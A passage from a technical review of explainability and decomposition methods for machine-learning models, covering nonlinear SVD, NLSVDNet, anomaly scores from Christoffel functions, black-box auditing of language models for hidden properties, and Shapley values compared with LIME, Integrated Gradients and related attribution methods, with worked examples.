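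The algorithm also reproduced the classifiers' outputs with errors near the limit of computer precision. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this test only checks the algebra and the code. It isn't evidence of a good approximation, because the lift contains the outputs.

### A check for underestimated gains

If a gain estimate is too low, the model's outputs at some input may be so large that the first m entries of the lifted vector are longer than the input. γ(x) is then negative and has no real square root, so the construction fails. For example, suppose the reference dataset for |x₁| contains only (3, 4) and (4, 3). The estimated gain is 0.8, and σ is 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. At the new input (1, 0), which has length 1, the first entry would be 1/σ = 1.125, and γ ≈ -0.27.

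The analyst has to run this check on new inputs because γ can't fall below ε on the reference inputs, which set the gains. The check also misses moderate errors. If the estimated gain of |x₁| were 0.95, σ would be 1.06, still above the true gain of 1, so γ would be positive everywhere.

The check is even weaker with more outputs. Suppose there are ten outputs, ε is 0.1 and every estimate is 64% of the true gain, as in the sampling test. γ would become negative only at an input where several outputs are large at once, such as five at full gain or all ten at 70% of it. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest γ found on the tested inputs. If it is positive, the σ's are large enough for those inputs, but the gain estimates may still be far too low.

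### What is orthonormal?

In the NLSVD, only the columns of U are orthonormal, and they are directions in output space. In the black-box algorithm, U only reorders the outputs, so each component is one of the model's original outputs, and the components are usually correlated over the reference dataset.

For the earlier model that outputs both AND and OR, an ordinary SVD of the outputs gave two uncorrelated functions. The NLSVD instead returns OR and AND themselves, which have a correlation of 1/3 when the features are independent. We use (-1, -1) as the anchor because both outputs are 0 there. OR becomes 1 when one feature changes, which is a distance of 2, so its gain is 1/2 = 0.5. AND becomes 1 only when both features change, which is a distance of √8 ≈ 2.83, so its gain is 1/√8 ≈ 0.35. The algorithm lists OR first because its gain is larger.

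The σ's also can't be used as shares of variance. OR and AND have the same variance, and OR has the higher gain only because a smaller change in the input can switch it on.

The algorithm doesn't recover a model's internal structure. Brown and colleagues built a function with two outputs by multiplying a norm-preserving map by weights of 10 and 1. The algorithm calculated σ's of 14.9 and 0.75 from the outputs. Even for a linear model, the algorithm constructs a nonlinear lift, so the result isn't the ordinary SVD.

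### NLSVDNet

The black-box lift also doesn't help much in finding inputs that produce a chosen output. In the example of |x₁|, suppose the analyst wants to raise the output from 3 to 5.56 and so changes the first entry of v(3, 4) from 2.70 to 5. The new vector isn't the lift of any input. The recovery rule still takes the direction from the last two entries and returns (3.92, 5.23), whose output is only 3.92.

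Brown and colleagues therefore designed NLSVDNet, a neural network that learns a more useful factorisation during training. It computes f(x) = Kg(x), where K is the matrix of the last layer, which is linear, and g is all the earlier layers. The network rescales g(x) to the same length as x. A second network learns to recover x from g(x), which encourages g to be injective but doesn't guarantee it. After training, an ordinary SVD of K gives U and Σ. U can now combine outputs instead of only reordering them, but computing U requires the network's weights, so this isn't a black-box method.

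The second network lets an analyst generate images by changing the internal vector g(x). Changing only the part that K ignores should vary the image without changing the classifier's scores. However, an altered vector may not correspond to any real input, and then the generated image can have different scores.

On MNIST, an ordinary autoencoder the same size as NLSVDNet produced images whose lengths differed by about 60% from the lengths of their internal vectors. The difference was negligible for NLSVDNet, as expected, because it rescales its vectors. Classification accuracy was almost the same, at 97.45% for NLSVDNet and 97.55% for the autoencoder.

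NLSVDNet also leaked less information about its training data than a conventional network did. Brown and colleagues tested this with an attack that tried to identify which images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, had been used in training. The attack ranked a training image above an unused one 63.5% of the time for NLSVDNet and 69.6% for the conventional network; random guessing would give 50%. The figure was 73.6% for the NLSVDNet architecture with ordinary training, so the protection came from the training method. Limiting the singular values of K did not by itself reduce the leak.

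### Class imbalance

Brown and colleagues also used NLSVDNet to study what happens when one class dominates the training data. For each of three datasets, they kept every image of one class and a fraction of the images from the other classes. They repeated this for all ten classes and eight fractions, training 80 networks per dataset. Each pair of figures below compares networks trained with 64% of the other classes' images to networks trained with 0.5%.

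| Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target dominance | 0.09 → 0.95 | 0.11 → 0.96 | 0.16 → 0.94 |
| Smallest singular value of K | 1.29 → 0.50 | 1.22 → 0.48 | 0.64 → 0.40 |
| Spread within classes ÷ spread between classes | 0.18 → 0.95 | 0.61 → 0.80 | 1.26 → 8.19 |
| Largest singular value ÷ second largest | 1.17 → 1.67 | 1.11 → 1.70 | 1.04 → 1.33 |
| Effective number of output directions | 9.0 → 5.9 | 9.0 → 5.3 | 9.6 → 8.8 |
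| Minority dominance | 0.09 → 0.29 | 0.09 → 0.27 | 0.08 → 0.74 |
| Share of minority signal that K ignores | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.70 → 0.58 | 0.83 → 0.74 |

Target dominance is the highest-gain direction's share of the squared size of g(x), counting only directions that affect the output and averaging over images of the overrepresented class. It rose to about 0.95 on all three datasets, so this direction came to represent the overrepresented class almost exclusively. The smallest singular value also fell on all three, and the classes became harder to separate, though only slightly on Fashion-MNIST.

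Other measures were less consistent. The ratio of the two largest singular values rose steadily on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but erratically on MNIST. Minority dominance, the same measure for the other classes, rose sharply only on CIFAR-10, where the network increasingly represented rare classes along the same direction as the common class. Brown and colleagues also suspected that information about rare classes would move into the part of g(x) that K ignores, but found no consistent sign of this.

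Removing images also made the training sets much smaller, from about 40,000 images to about 6,300 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the networks had correspondingly fewer training updates. Some of the changes may therefore be due to less training rather than imbalance. Training on equally small but balanced datasets would help separate the two effects.

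## How are components used to classify or characterise predictions and models?

Some uses of components explain a prediction, but only by showing which terms add up to it. Others only detect something, such as an unusual input or a model with a hidden property, and the analyst still has to find the reason. The signs of class imbalance in NLSVDNet are an example of detection.

### Describing a prediction by its terms

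At a given input, each coefficient multiplied by the value of its function gives one term. The terms add up to the model's output, apart from any residual. For AND with independent features, they are:

| x₁ | x₂ | Constant | x₁ term | x₂ term | Interaction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
| +1 | -1 | ¼ | ¼ | -¼ | -¼ | 0 |
| -1 | +1 | ¼ | -¼ | ¼ | -¼ | 0 |
| -1 | -1 | ¼ | -¼ | -¼ | ¼ | 0 |

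The last three rows have the same output but different terms. In the second row, the constant and x₁ each add ¼, while x₂ and the interaction each subtract ¼. This sum explains the output of 0. To get a single number for each feature, the analyst also needs a rule for dividing up the interaction, such as the one used to calculate Shapley values.

An analyst can group predictions whose terms are similar. Similarity is usually measured by the Euclidean distance between two lists of terms. Here that distance is 0.71 for every pair of rows, so it gives no basis for grouping the predictions, even though three of the outputs are equal.

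Principal functions group predictions by their predicted probabilities. If the analyst multiplies each fⱼ(x) by √λⱼ, the squared distance between inputs x and x′ in these coordinates is the sum over all labels y of [p(y|x) - p(y|x′)]²/p̄(y). Two inputs with the same predicted probabilities therefore have the same coordinates, however different their features are.

Hsu and colleagues plotted 4,898 wines by their first two principal functions, using 11 chemical measurements as the input and a quality rating as the label. The six rating levels formed only three groups: ratings up to 4, ratings of 5, and ratings of 6 or more. The best wines tended to have low citric and volatile acidity and high sulphates. In the recipe data, the second principal function separated Mexican cuisine from the others. Hsu and colleagues also plotted individual ingredients as if each were a complete recipe, and found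 curry near Indian dishes and tortillas near Mexican ones. Few real recipes have only one ingredient, so these positions are extrapolations. Both experiments used recorded labels, so they show that the groups can be easy to interpret but not how well the groups describe a classifier.

### Classifying with only a few components

An analyst can turn the reconstitution formula into a simplified classifier by keeping only the first few components and choosing the label with the highest resulting probability. The noisy AND classifier has only one non-constant component, so keeping it reproduces the exact probabilities.

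With three labels, dropping a component can change the result. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, predict how many of two independent features are +1. Each cell gives the probabilities that A and B assign to counts of zero, one and two.

| Features | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Both +1 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.65 | 0.00, 0.20, 0.80 |
| Different | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| Both -1 | 0.65, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.00 |

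Both classifiers give the correct count the highest probability for every input. They also have the same two principal functions of the input, x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, but their principal inertia components differ. These are 0.64 and 0.16 for A, and 0.36 and 0.64 for B.

B's leading function is therefore (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Keeping only this component gives probabilities of -0.15, 0.50 and 0.65 when both features are +1. A negative probability is meaningless, but the highest value still belongs to the correct count for every input. The analyst can set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1.

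A's leading function is x₁x₂. As in the earlier three-label example, keeping only this component makes counts of zero and two equally likely whenever the features agree. The dropped component has size 0.16, compared with 0.36 for B, yet dropping it harms the predicted labels more. For an analyst who cares about labels, how often the simplified and full classifiers agree is therefore a better measure than the size of the dropped components. Hsu and colleagues don't report this agreement.

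The simplified classifier is most useful when a neural network such as the F-Net estimates the principal functions, because the classifier can then label new inputs without querying the original model. If the analyst instead computes the functions from the model's own probabilities, the full prediction is already available, so truncation only shows how many components matter.

### Flagging unusual inputs

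The sum of the squared basis functions measures how unusual an input is:

κ(x) = φ₁(x)² + … + φₖ(x)²

Each function's square averages one over the reference dataset, so κ averages k. At a reference input, κ divided by n is what statisticians call leverage, the amount the fitted value changes when the model's output there changes by one.

When the basis spans all polynomials up to some degree, κ is the inverse of the Christoffel function, a tool from approximation theory. Grivet, Henrion and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable anomaly detection via a univariate Christoffel function*, note that κ is the same for every orthonormal basis of these polynomials. The order of the candidates in Gram-Schmidt therefore doesn't affect κ.

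The Christoffel function at x is the smallest average square that a polynomial can have over the data while equalling 1 at x. If x is far from the data, a polynomial can equal 1 there and stay close to 0 on the data, so the Christoffel function is small and κ is large. As the degree rises, κ grows at least exponentially outside the region the data come from, but at most polynomially inside it.

On the ten correlated inputs used earlier for AND, κ computed from all four basis functions is 2.5 when the features agree and 10 when they differ. Its average over the ten inputs is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, the number of functions. The leverage of the input (+1, -1) is 10/10 = 1, so the fitted value there depends entirely on the one example at that input.

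If the basis contains only the constant and single-feature linear terms, κ is one plus the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean while accounting for correlations between features. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this distance as a widely used score for detecting inputs unlike the training data, though it is usually applied to a classifier's internal features.

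When the basis is built from the inputs alone, κ detects unusual inputs, because the basis doesn't depend on the model. With principal functions, κ detects inputs whose predictions are unusual. For the noisy AND classifier, this second κ is 4 when both features are +1 and 1.33 otherwise. Neither version shows why an input or prediction is unusual, but the largest squared terms indicate which components to examine.

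Grivet and colleagues tested κ on 47 datasets from ADBench, a collection of labelled anomaly-detection problems. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every anomaly ranks above every normal input. They compared κ with a new univariate version and with Isolation Forest, which scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the rest.

| Datasets | Ordinary κ | Univariate version | Isolation Forest |
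|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 records | 0.349 | 0.527 | 0.537 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 records | 0.275 | 0.413 | 0.365 |
| Over 10,000 records | 0.309 | 0.334 | 0.316 |
| Over 50 features | 0.049 | 0.361 | 0.302 |
| All | 0.259 | 0.414 | 0.386 |

The first three rows cover datasets with at most 50 features. Ordinary κ nearly matched Isolation Forest on the large datasets, but it was almost useless on those with more than 50 features because the number of polynomials becomes unmanageable. The averages seem to count failed runs as zero, so they reflect computing limits as well as poor detection.

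The univariate version avoids this problem by replacing the features with a single quantity, the squared distance. For each input x, it computes κ from the squared distances between x and all the reference inputs, and evaluates it at a distance of zero. With polynomials of degree one, the score is 1 + (mean/standard deviation)² of the squared distances. An input far from all the others has a high mean relative to the standard deviation, so it gets a high score.

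Grivet and colleagues tried degrees from two to eight and reported the best one for each dataset, but ran Isolation Forest with its default settings. Picking the best degree requires knowing which points are anomalies. The overall lead of 0.414 to 0.386 is therefore weak evidence that the univariate version is better.

*CLOE* (Billet, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct its input, to compress each input to eight numbers, and computes κ on those numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the average κ. The basis is built from 80% of each training batch, while κ is averaged over the whole batch. If the whole batch were used for both, the average κ would always equal the number of basis functions and training couldn't reduce it.

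On 15 datasets with up to 1,555 features, CLOE ranked a random anomaly above a random normal input 87.1% of the time on average. Kernel density estimation, an older method that measures how densely the normal inputs surround a point, scored 85.7%. Removing the κ term from training reduced CLOE's score to 72.2%. Replacing κ with kernel density estimation inside the autoencoder reduced it to 67.6%, but this version scored exactly 50% on five datasets, the same as random guessing. It may have failed to train, so the comparison is weak evidence about κ itself.

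Billet and colleagues flag any input whose κ exceeds the highest value in the training data. They evaluated this threshold with the F1 score, which is high only if the method finds most anomalies and raises few false alarms. The average score was 0.513, compared with 0.580 for the best threshold they could choose when they knew which inputs were anomalies. But on handwritten digits, the scores were 0.063 and 0.375. Both studies looked for anomalies in data, and neither tested whether a model makes more mistakes on the flagged inputs.

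A large residual is another warning sign, and this one depends on the model. It means the retained components describe a particular prediction badly. On the ten correlated inputs, dropping the interaction from AND leaves a residual of 0.1 when the features agree and -0.4 when they differ, because least squares fits the common inputs more closely. When all four combinations are equally common, the residual has magnitude ¼ for every input, so no input stands out. Reconstruction error, another standard score in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is similar but measures how badly a model reproduces the input rather than the output.

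### Explaining a model by reference examples

Ghidini, Multerer and colleagues (2024), in *Observation-specific explanations through scattered data approximation*, give an importance score to each reference input instead of each feature. They approximate the model by a weighted sum

f*(x) = c₁K(x₁, x) + … + cₙK(xₙ, x)

where the kernel K measures how similar x is to each reference input. The aim is to reproduce the model with as few nonzero weights as possible. They use an algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit:

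1. Choose the reference input whose kernel function, added to those already chosen, gives the smallest maximum error on the reference dataset.
2. Use Gram-Schmidt to make this function orthonormal to the earlier ones, and add it to the approximation.
3. Repeat until the error is within a chosen tolerance.
4. Rewrite the result in terms of the original kernel functions, so that each weight belongs to one reference input.
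5. Divide the absolute value of each weight by the largest one to get scores between 0 and 1.

Step 4 is necessary because each orthonormal function combines several reference inputs. The functions are orthonormal under the kernel's inner product, not under averages over the data, so their squared coefficients aren't shares of variance.

| Function | Reference inputs | Inputs chosen |
|---|---|---|
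| x₁² + x₂² + 1 | 1,000 | 36 |
| Ackley function, a surface with many peaks and dips | 1,000 | 370 |
| Boosted model predicting the length of possums | 101 | 20 |

The approximations were accurate, with errors of around 0.0001 for the two formulas and 0.001 for the possum model. Most of the highest-scoring inputs were in sparse areas or near the edge of the data. One of the two most important possums had a narrow head, long feet and long ears, while the other had a wide head, short feet and small ears.

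Ghidini and colleagues interpret the scores as each example's influence on the model's predictions, but the first two functions are formulas that weren't learned from data, so no example could have influenced them. The scores show the examples needed to reproduce the function with a particular kernel. To measure influence on a trained model, an analyst would have to remove examples and retrain it, or estimate the effect of doing so. Ghidini and colleagues also note that the selection depends on the kernel and leave studying this to future work.

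*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduces SimplEx, another method for explaining predictions by examples, for analysts who can see the model's internal activity. SimplEx approximates a new input's internal representation by a weighted average of the representations of chosen examples. The model's last layer must be linear, so that the same weighted average of the examples' outputs approximates the new input's output. A doctor could use this to compare a new patient with patients they know. A large distance between the true representation and its approximation indicates that the examples can't explain the input.

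### Comparing two classifiers

Classifiers A and B above choose the same label for every input, so their accuracy is identical. Their principal inertia components still show that A better indicates whether the features agree, while B better indicates which way they agree.

Hsu and colleagues turn this idea into a metric. Take any label score h with average zero and average square one, and write it in terms of a classifier's label functions as α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …. The share of its variance that the input accounts for is

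α₁²λ₁ + α₂²λ₂ + …

They call this the accuracy of h, although it doesn't involve the true labels. The metric is the largest possible ratio of the first classifier's accuracy to the second's, over all label scores. It equals the square of the largest singular value of

M = Λ₁^(1/2) G₁ᵀ D G₂ Λ₂^(-1/2)

Each G contains one classifier's label functions, and each Λ contains that classifier's principal inertia components. D contains the label frequencies, which the formula assumes are the same for both classifiers.

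For A relative to B, the largest ratio is 0.64/0.36 = 1.8, from the label score that separates a count of one from the others. For B relative to A, it is 0.64/0.16 = 4, from the score that separates zero from two. Both ratios exceed 1, so each classifier is more informative than the other about some label score. If only one ratio exceeded 1, that classifier would be at least as informative as the other about every label score. The score that gives the largest ratio also shows which labels the difference involves, but not which features cause it.

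Hsu and colleagues applied the metric to data on 7,214 criminal defendants. They compared COMPAS with a random forest, a logistic regression and a neural network that they trained to predict reoffending. The inputs were charge severity, number of prior crimes and age category. They grouped each model's risk scores, from 0 to 9, into low, medium and high, choosing boundaries that gave the four models similar label frequencies.

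The ratios were small when COMPAS was the first model, so the three features predicted its labels less well than they predicted the other models' labels. The neural network had the largest ratios. Hsu and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to its use of information that isn't in the dataset. Defendants with the same values for the three features can receive different scores, and these differences look like random noise. The experiment therefore detects a difference between the models but doesn't show that COMPAS is less accurate, because the ratios would also be small if COMPAS used the extra information well.

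### Classifying models from their answers

An auditor may want to know whether a language model has a hidden property, such as training on a sensitive topic. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, compare the model with others known to have or lack the property. They send the same queries to every model, convert each response to a vector, and measure the distances between the models' responses. They then represent each model as a point in a space with about eight dimensions, so that the distances between points match the differences between responses. Finally, they train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups.

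The factorisation describes which queries are useful. For query q and models f and f′, the squared distance between responses is

d²(q; f, f′) = α₁(q)φ₁(f, f′) + … + α_r(q)φ_r(f, f′)

Each φ measures how much the two models differ in some respect, and each α measures how strongly the query reveals that difference. No α or φ is negative. Helm and colleagues call a query "orthogonal" if all its α's are zero, so the word here describes an uninformative query, not two functions with a zero inner product.

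The α's are estimated from the SVD of a table with one row per query and one column per pair of models. The singular vectors are orthonormal, but the α's and φ's usually aren't. The number of large singular values estimates r, and the leading singular vectors for the rows show which queries are informative.

Let ρ be the share of queries with a zero weight for a given φ. The probability that m random queries all miss that difference is ρᵐ. Helm and colleagues prove that the probability of doing no better than chance is at most the sum of ρᵐ over all φ's, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labelled models grows. With one φ and ρ = 0.7, ten queries reduce the sum to 2.8%. More queries can't make up for too few labelled models. In a simulation with ten φ's, 100 models weren't enough, because the differences could combine in 1,024 ways.

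They tested the method on three auditing tasks:

- **Training data.** Of 100 fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, half had seen questions about politics and government.
- **Hidden instructions.** Of 100 assistants built on a Mistral model, half had an instruction to prefer natural, time-tested approaches.
- **Restricted documents.** Of 120 assistants for a fictional company, half could access internal finance or personnel files.

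The table shows the error rate on systems that the classifier hadn't seen, using a random forest trained on 70% of the systems.

| Queries | Training data | Hidden instructions | Restricted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 39% | 17% |
| 5 | 22% | 33% | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| 25 | 14% | 13% | 0% |
| 100 | 12% | 4% | 0% |

These queries came from a set that Helm and colleagues had designed to reveal the difference, such as political questions for the first task. A real auditor might not know what to ask, but could use the factorisation to select queries. In all three tasks, the queries it selected had lower error rates than random queries from the full set, though higher than those of the designed queries. With informative and uninformative queries weighted equally, about 70% of its choices matched the design. The selection also depends on the tool that converts responses to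 vectors, and with one alternative it was no better than chance for hidden instructions.

Even the queries meant to be uninformative allowed better-than-chance classification, so few queries are truly orthogonal. The estimated r was 1 in every task, including the one with two kinds of restricted document. Finance and personnel questions both mostly revealed whether an assistant had extra information.

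The main practical obstacle is obtaining the labelled collection. Each task used at least 100 systems with known properties, all built on the same base model. An auditor examining a commercial system would rarely have such a collection, and the experiments don't test whether a classifier trained on one base model works on another. The method also only detects the property. The query weights show which questions separate the groups, but the auditor has to read the responses to find out how the groups differ.

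## How do the components compare with Shapley values and other attribution methods?

A feature attribution gives each input feature one number for its contribution to a prediction, while a decomposition gives a function for each feature, group of features or pattern in the outputs. Shapley values are a widely used type of attribution. When features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its own functional ANOVA component plus an equal share of each interaction that includes it.

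### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. For a model, the members are the d features. The value v(u) of a group of features u is usually the output that an analyst would expect from knowing only those features. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = (1/d) Σ [v(u ∪ {j}) - v(u)] / C(d - 1, |u|)

The sum covers every group u that leaves out j. Here |u| is the number of features in u, and C(d - 1, |u|) is the number of groups of that size that leave out j. We get the same value if we add the features one at a time, record how much v changes when we add j, and average this change over all possible orders.

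The rule has four properties:

- The values add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none.
- A feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Two features that always change v by the same amount get equal values.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. Mase and colleagues consider the last one the most debatable. They also point out that the properties don't determine v, and that the important differences between Shapley methods come from the choice of v.

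An exact calculation uses d × 2^(d-1) changes in v, which is over ten million for twenty features, so analysts usually sample some of the orders.

### Removing a feature

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the analyst needs something to put in its place. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, describe three common choices:

- **Baseline.** Replace the missing features with fixed values, such as their averages.
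- **Marginal.** Average the output over values of the missing features from the reference dataset, ignoring the values of the known features.
- **Conditional.** Average the output over the values of the missing features that occur together with the known ones.

SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Its KernelSHAP version works with any model the analyst can query, while TreeSHAP runs faster on tree models by using their structure.

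Marginal and conditional removal agree when features are independent. They differ for AND on the ten inputs used earlier, where the features have a correlation of 0.6. At the input (+1, -1), the calculation is:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, no features known | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only x₁ known | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Only x₂ known | 0 | 0 |
| Both known | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.05 | 0.20 |
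| Shapley value of x₂ | -0.45 | -0.60 |

Knowing that x₁ is +1 raises the conditional average to 0.8 because x₂ is then usually +1 too. Marginal removal does not account for this dependence. Both pairs of values add up to -0.4, the difference between the output and its mean.

The choice matters even more for a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose the model outputs x₁, and x₂ again has a correlation of 0.6 with x₁. At (+1, +1), marginal removal gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0. Conditional removal gives them 0.7 and 0.3, because x₂ helps predict x₁.

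Researchers disagree about whether a method should give credit to features the model doesn't use. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls such credit undesirable. Mase and colleagues want a method to be able to give it, because a lending algorithm that never receives an applicant's race can still treat racial groups differently through other features. An auditor looking for this effect needs the conditional version, while an engineer who wants to know which features the model uses needs the marginal one.

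### Why each interaction splits equally

For AND with independent features, the expected output is ¼ if no features are known, ½ if one feature is known to be +1, and 1 if both are. At (+1, +1), x₁ therefore adds ¼ if it is revealed first and ½ if it is revealed second. Its Shapley value is the average, 3/8.

The functional ANOVA terms give the same answer. At this input, the x₁ term and the interaction are each ¼, so x₁ gets ¼ plus half the interaction, for a total of 3/8. x₂ also gets 3/8. The two values add up to ¾, which is the output (1) minus the mean (¼).

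The general argument is short. With independent features, the expected output given a group of features is the sum of all the components that involve only those features. As the analyst adds features one at a time, each component enters this sum when the last of its features arrives. Each of its features is last in an equal share of the orders, so

φⱼ(x) = sum of f_S(x)/|S| over all groups S that contain j

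*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) also writes SHAP as a weighted sum of functional ANOVA components. The equal split doesn't require independence. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, prove it for any v. For two features, they define the interaction as v({1, 2}) - v({1}) - v({2}) + v(∅), where ∅ is the empty group, and larger interactions follow the same pattern. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) adds the converse, that every decomposition into functions of feature groups corresponds to some choice of v.

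The components that the Shapley value divides depend on whether the features are independent. When features are correlated, the components are generally not orthogonal. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes that marginal removal gives a minimal decomposition, one without unnecessary components, but conditional removal does not. For the model that outputs x₁, conditional removal produces three components: x₁, 0.6x₂ and an interaction of -0.6x₂. The last two cancel in the output, but the Shapley value splits the interaction equally between x₁ and x₂, so x₂ still gets 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3 at (+1, +1).

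Ferrere and colleagues instead divide the hierarchically orthogonal components equally. For the correlated AND at (+1, -1), this gives 0.05 and -0.45, the same values as marginal removal. The two methods can differ for other models.

Principal functions are not assigned to particular features, but an analyst can use Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributes to each function. Shapley values are linear in the model, so the values for a classifier's output are the weighted sum of the values for its principal functions. The analyst can therefore calculate the values for each principal function once and reuse them for every label.

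### What the single number hides

Shapley values discard information by adding a feature's share of each interaction to its own effect. For example, the models x₁x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂, again with independent features, both output 1 at (+1, +1) and give each feature a Shapley value of ½ there. Changing x₂ to -1 reduces the first model's output to -1 and the second's to 0, while changing both features leaves the first model's output at 1 and reduces the second's to -1. The components distinguish the two models because the first has only an interaction and the second has only single-feature effects.

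A feature's effects can also cancel. For the model ½x₁ - x₁x₂ at (+1, +1), the x₁ term is ½ and the interaction is -1. The Shapley value of x₁ is ½ - ½ = 0, even though changing x₁ to -1 would raise the output from -½ to ½. Shapley values for many inputs can reveal such effects, but an applicant who receives an explanation of one decision sees only that x₁ has a value of zero.

### Dividing up the variance

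Sobol indices and Shapley effects describe a model's behaviour over the whole dataset. With independent features, a feature's first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance due to its own component. Its total index also includes every interaction that involves it. For AND, each feature has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. When there are interactions, the total indices add up to more than one because each interaction contributes to the total index of every feature in it.

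A Shapley effect divides each interaction's variance equally among the features involved, so each of AND's two features gets half of the total variance. According to Mase and colleagues, when features are independent, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order Sobol index and the midpoint of the first-order and total indices. Sobol indices are easier to estimate, so they provide a quick check on the Shapley effect.

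An analyst with an orthonormal basis of feature products can compute Shapley effects from the coefficients by dividing each squared coefficient equally among the features in its basis function. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) uses polynomial coefficients this way to measure how much a decision depends on sensitive features such as gender. The analyst can reuse the same coefficients for different groups of features without running the model again.

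One of Ruess's examples has three independent yes-or-no features. The output equals the second feature when the first is "yes" and the third feature when it is "no". With features coded as ±1 and outputs as 0 or 1, the model is

½ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₃ + ¼x₁x₂ - ¼x₁x₃

The variance is ¼. The Shapley effect of x₁ is 1/16, because x₁ receives half of the 1/16 contributed by each of its two interactions. The effects of x₂ and x₃ are 3/32 each. (Ruess gives 1/32 for x₁, but then the effects would not add up to ¼.) The first-order index of x₁ is zero, although x₁ determines which of the other two features matters.

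Shapley-Owen effects extend the idea to groups by measuring how much the features in a group interact. Here they are 1/16 for x₁ and x₂, 1/16 for x₁ and x₃, and zero for x₂ and x₃. The zero means only that x₂ and x₃ don't interact. Together they explain half of the variance, so Ruess is mistaken to conclude from the zero that the decision is completely unbiased with respect to the pair.

When features are correlated, Shapley effects use conditional averages and are never negative. For the earlier model x₁ - ½x₂, where the covariance method gave x₂ a negative share, the Shapley effects are 0.565 for x₁ and 0.085 for x₂. However, Shapley effects do not separate the influence of interactions from that of correlation.

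### LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. The analyst generates nearby inputs, runs the black box on them and gives the closest ones the most weight in the fit. The slopes of the linear model are the attributions, and they depend on what the analyst counts as "nearby". A linear fit may also describe a strongly curved model badly.

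Integrated Gradients averages the output's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the input of interest, then multiplies each average by the feature's total change. Like baseline Shapley values, the attributions add up to the change in output, but they can divide interactions differently. For the model x₁²x₂ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of the output to x₁ and one third to x₂, while baseline Shapley gives each feature half. Integrated Gradients relies on gradients, so it isn't suitable for decision trees, whose outputs are flat except for sudden jumps.

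Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's accuracy falls, so it needs the correct labels. If the features are independent and we instead measure squared error against the model's original outputs, the expected error after shuffling is twice the variance counted by the feature's total Sobol index. For AND, this error is ¼ for each feature.

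The table compares the usual forms of these methods.

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | New inputs? | Interactions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Slopes of a linear fit near one input | Queries | Yes | Absorbs them into the slopes | Usually ignores it |
| Integrated Gradients | Each feature's part in the change from a baseline | Gradients | Yes | Splits them according to the path | Ignores it |
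| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy from shuffling a feature | Queries and labels | Yes | Counts them in full for each feature | Breaks it by shuffling |
| Sobol indices | Shares of output variance | Usually queries | Usually | Leaves them out or counts them in full | Assumes there is none |
| Marginal Shapley | Each feature's part in one prediction's departure from the mean | Queries | Yes | Splits them equally | Ignores it |
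| Conditional Shapley | The same | Usually queries and a model of the features | Usually | Splits them equally | Credits features that predict others |
| Cohort Shapley | The same | Stored outputs | No | Splits them equally | Credits features that predict others |
| Functional ANOVA | A function for each feature or group | Stored outputs suffice for some versions | Not in those versions | Keeps them separate | Leaves overlap between components |

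*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreements between attributions of the same type to two choices: how a method removes features and how much of each interaction it counts. For example, suppose the model is 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ is equally likely to be -1 or +1. A method that ignores interactions gives x₁ an attribution of zero, while one that counts them in full gives it 3x₁x₂. If the analyst looks only at inputs where x₂ is +1, both methods give 3x₁. *GRANITE* therefore divides the data into regions where the methods agree. This makes the attributions easier to interpret, but the analyst has several explanations of the model instead of one.

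### Cohort Shapley

Cohort Shapley avoids making new inputs. The analyst defines what counts as similar for each feature, such as having the same value or differing by less than a chosen amount. For a group of features u, the cohort contains every reference input similar to the target input on all the features in u. The value v(u) is the cohort's average output minus the overall average. The analyst then applies the Shapley formula to these values.

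For the ten correlated AND inputs, we can call two inputs similar on a feature when their values of it are equal. The cohort for x₁ = +1 then contains four inputs with output 1 and one with output 0, so its average output is 0.8. Cohort Shapley therefore gives the same values at (+1, -1) as the conditional method in the earlier table, 0.20 and -0.60.

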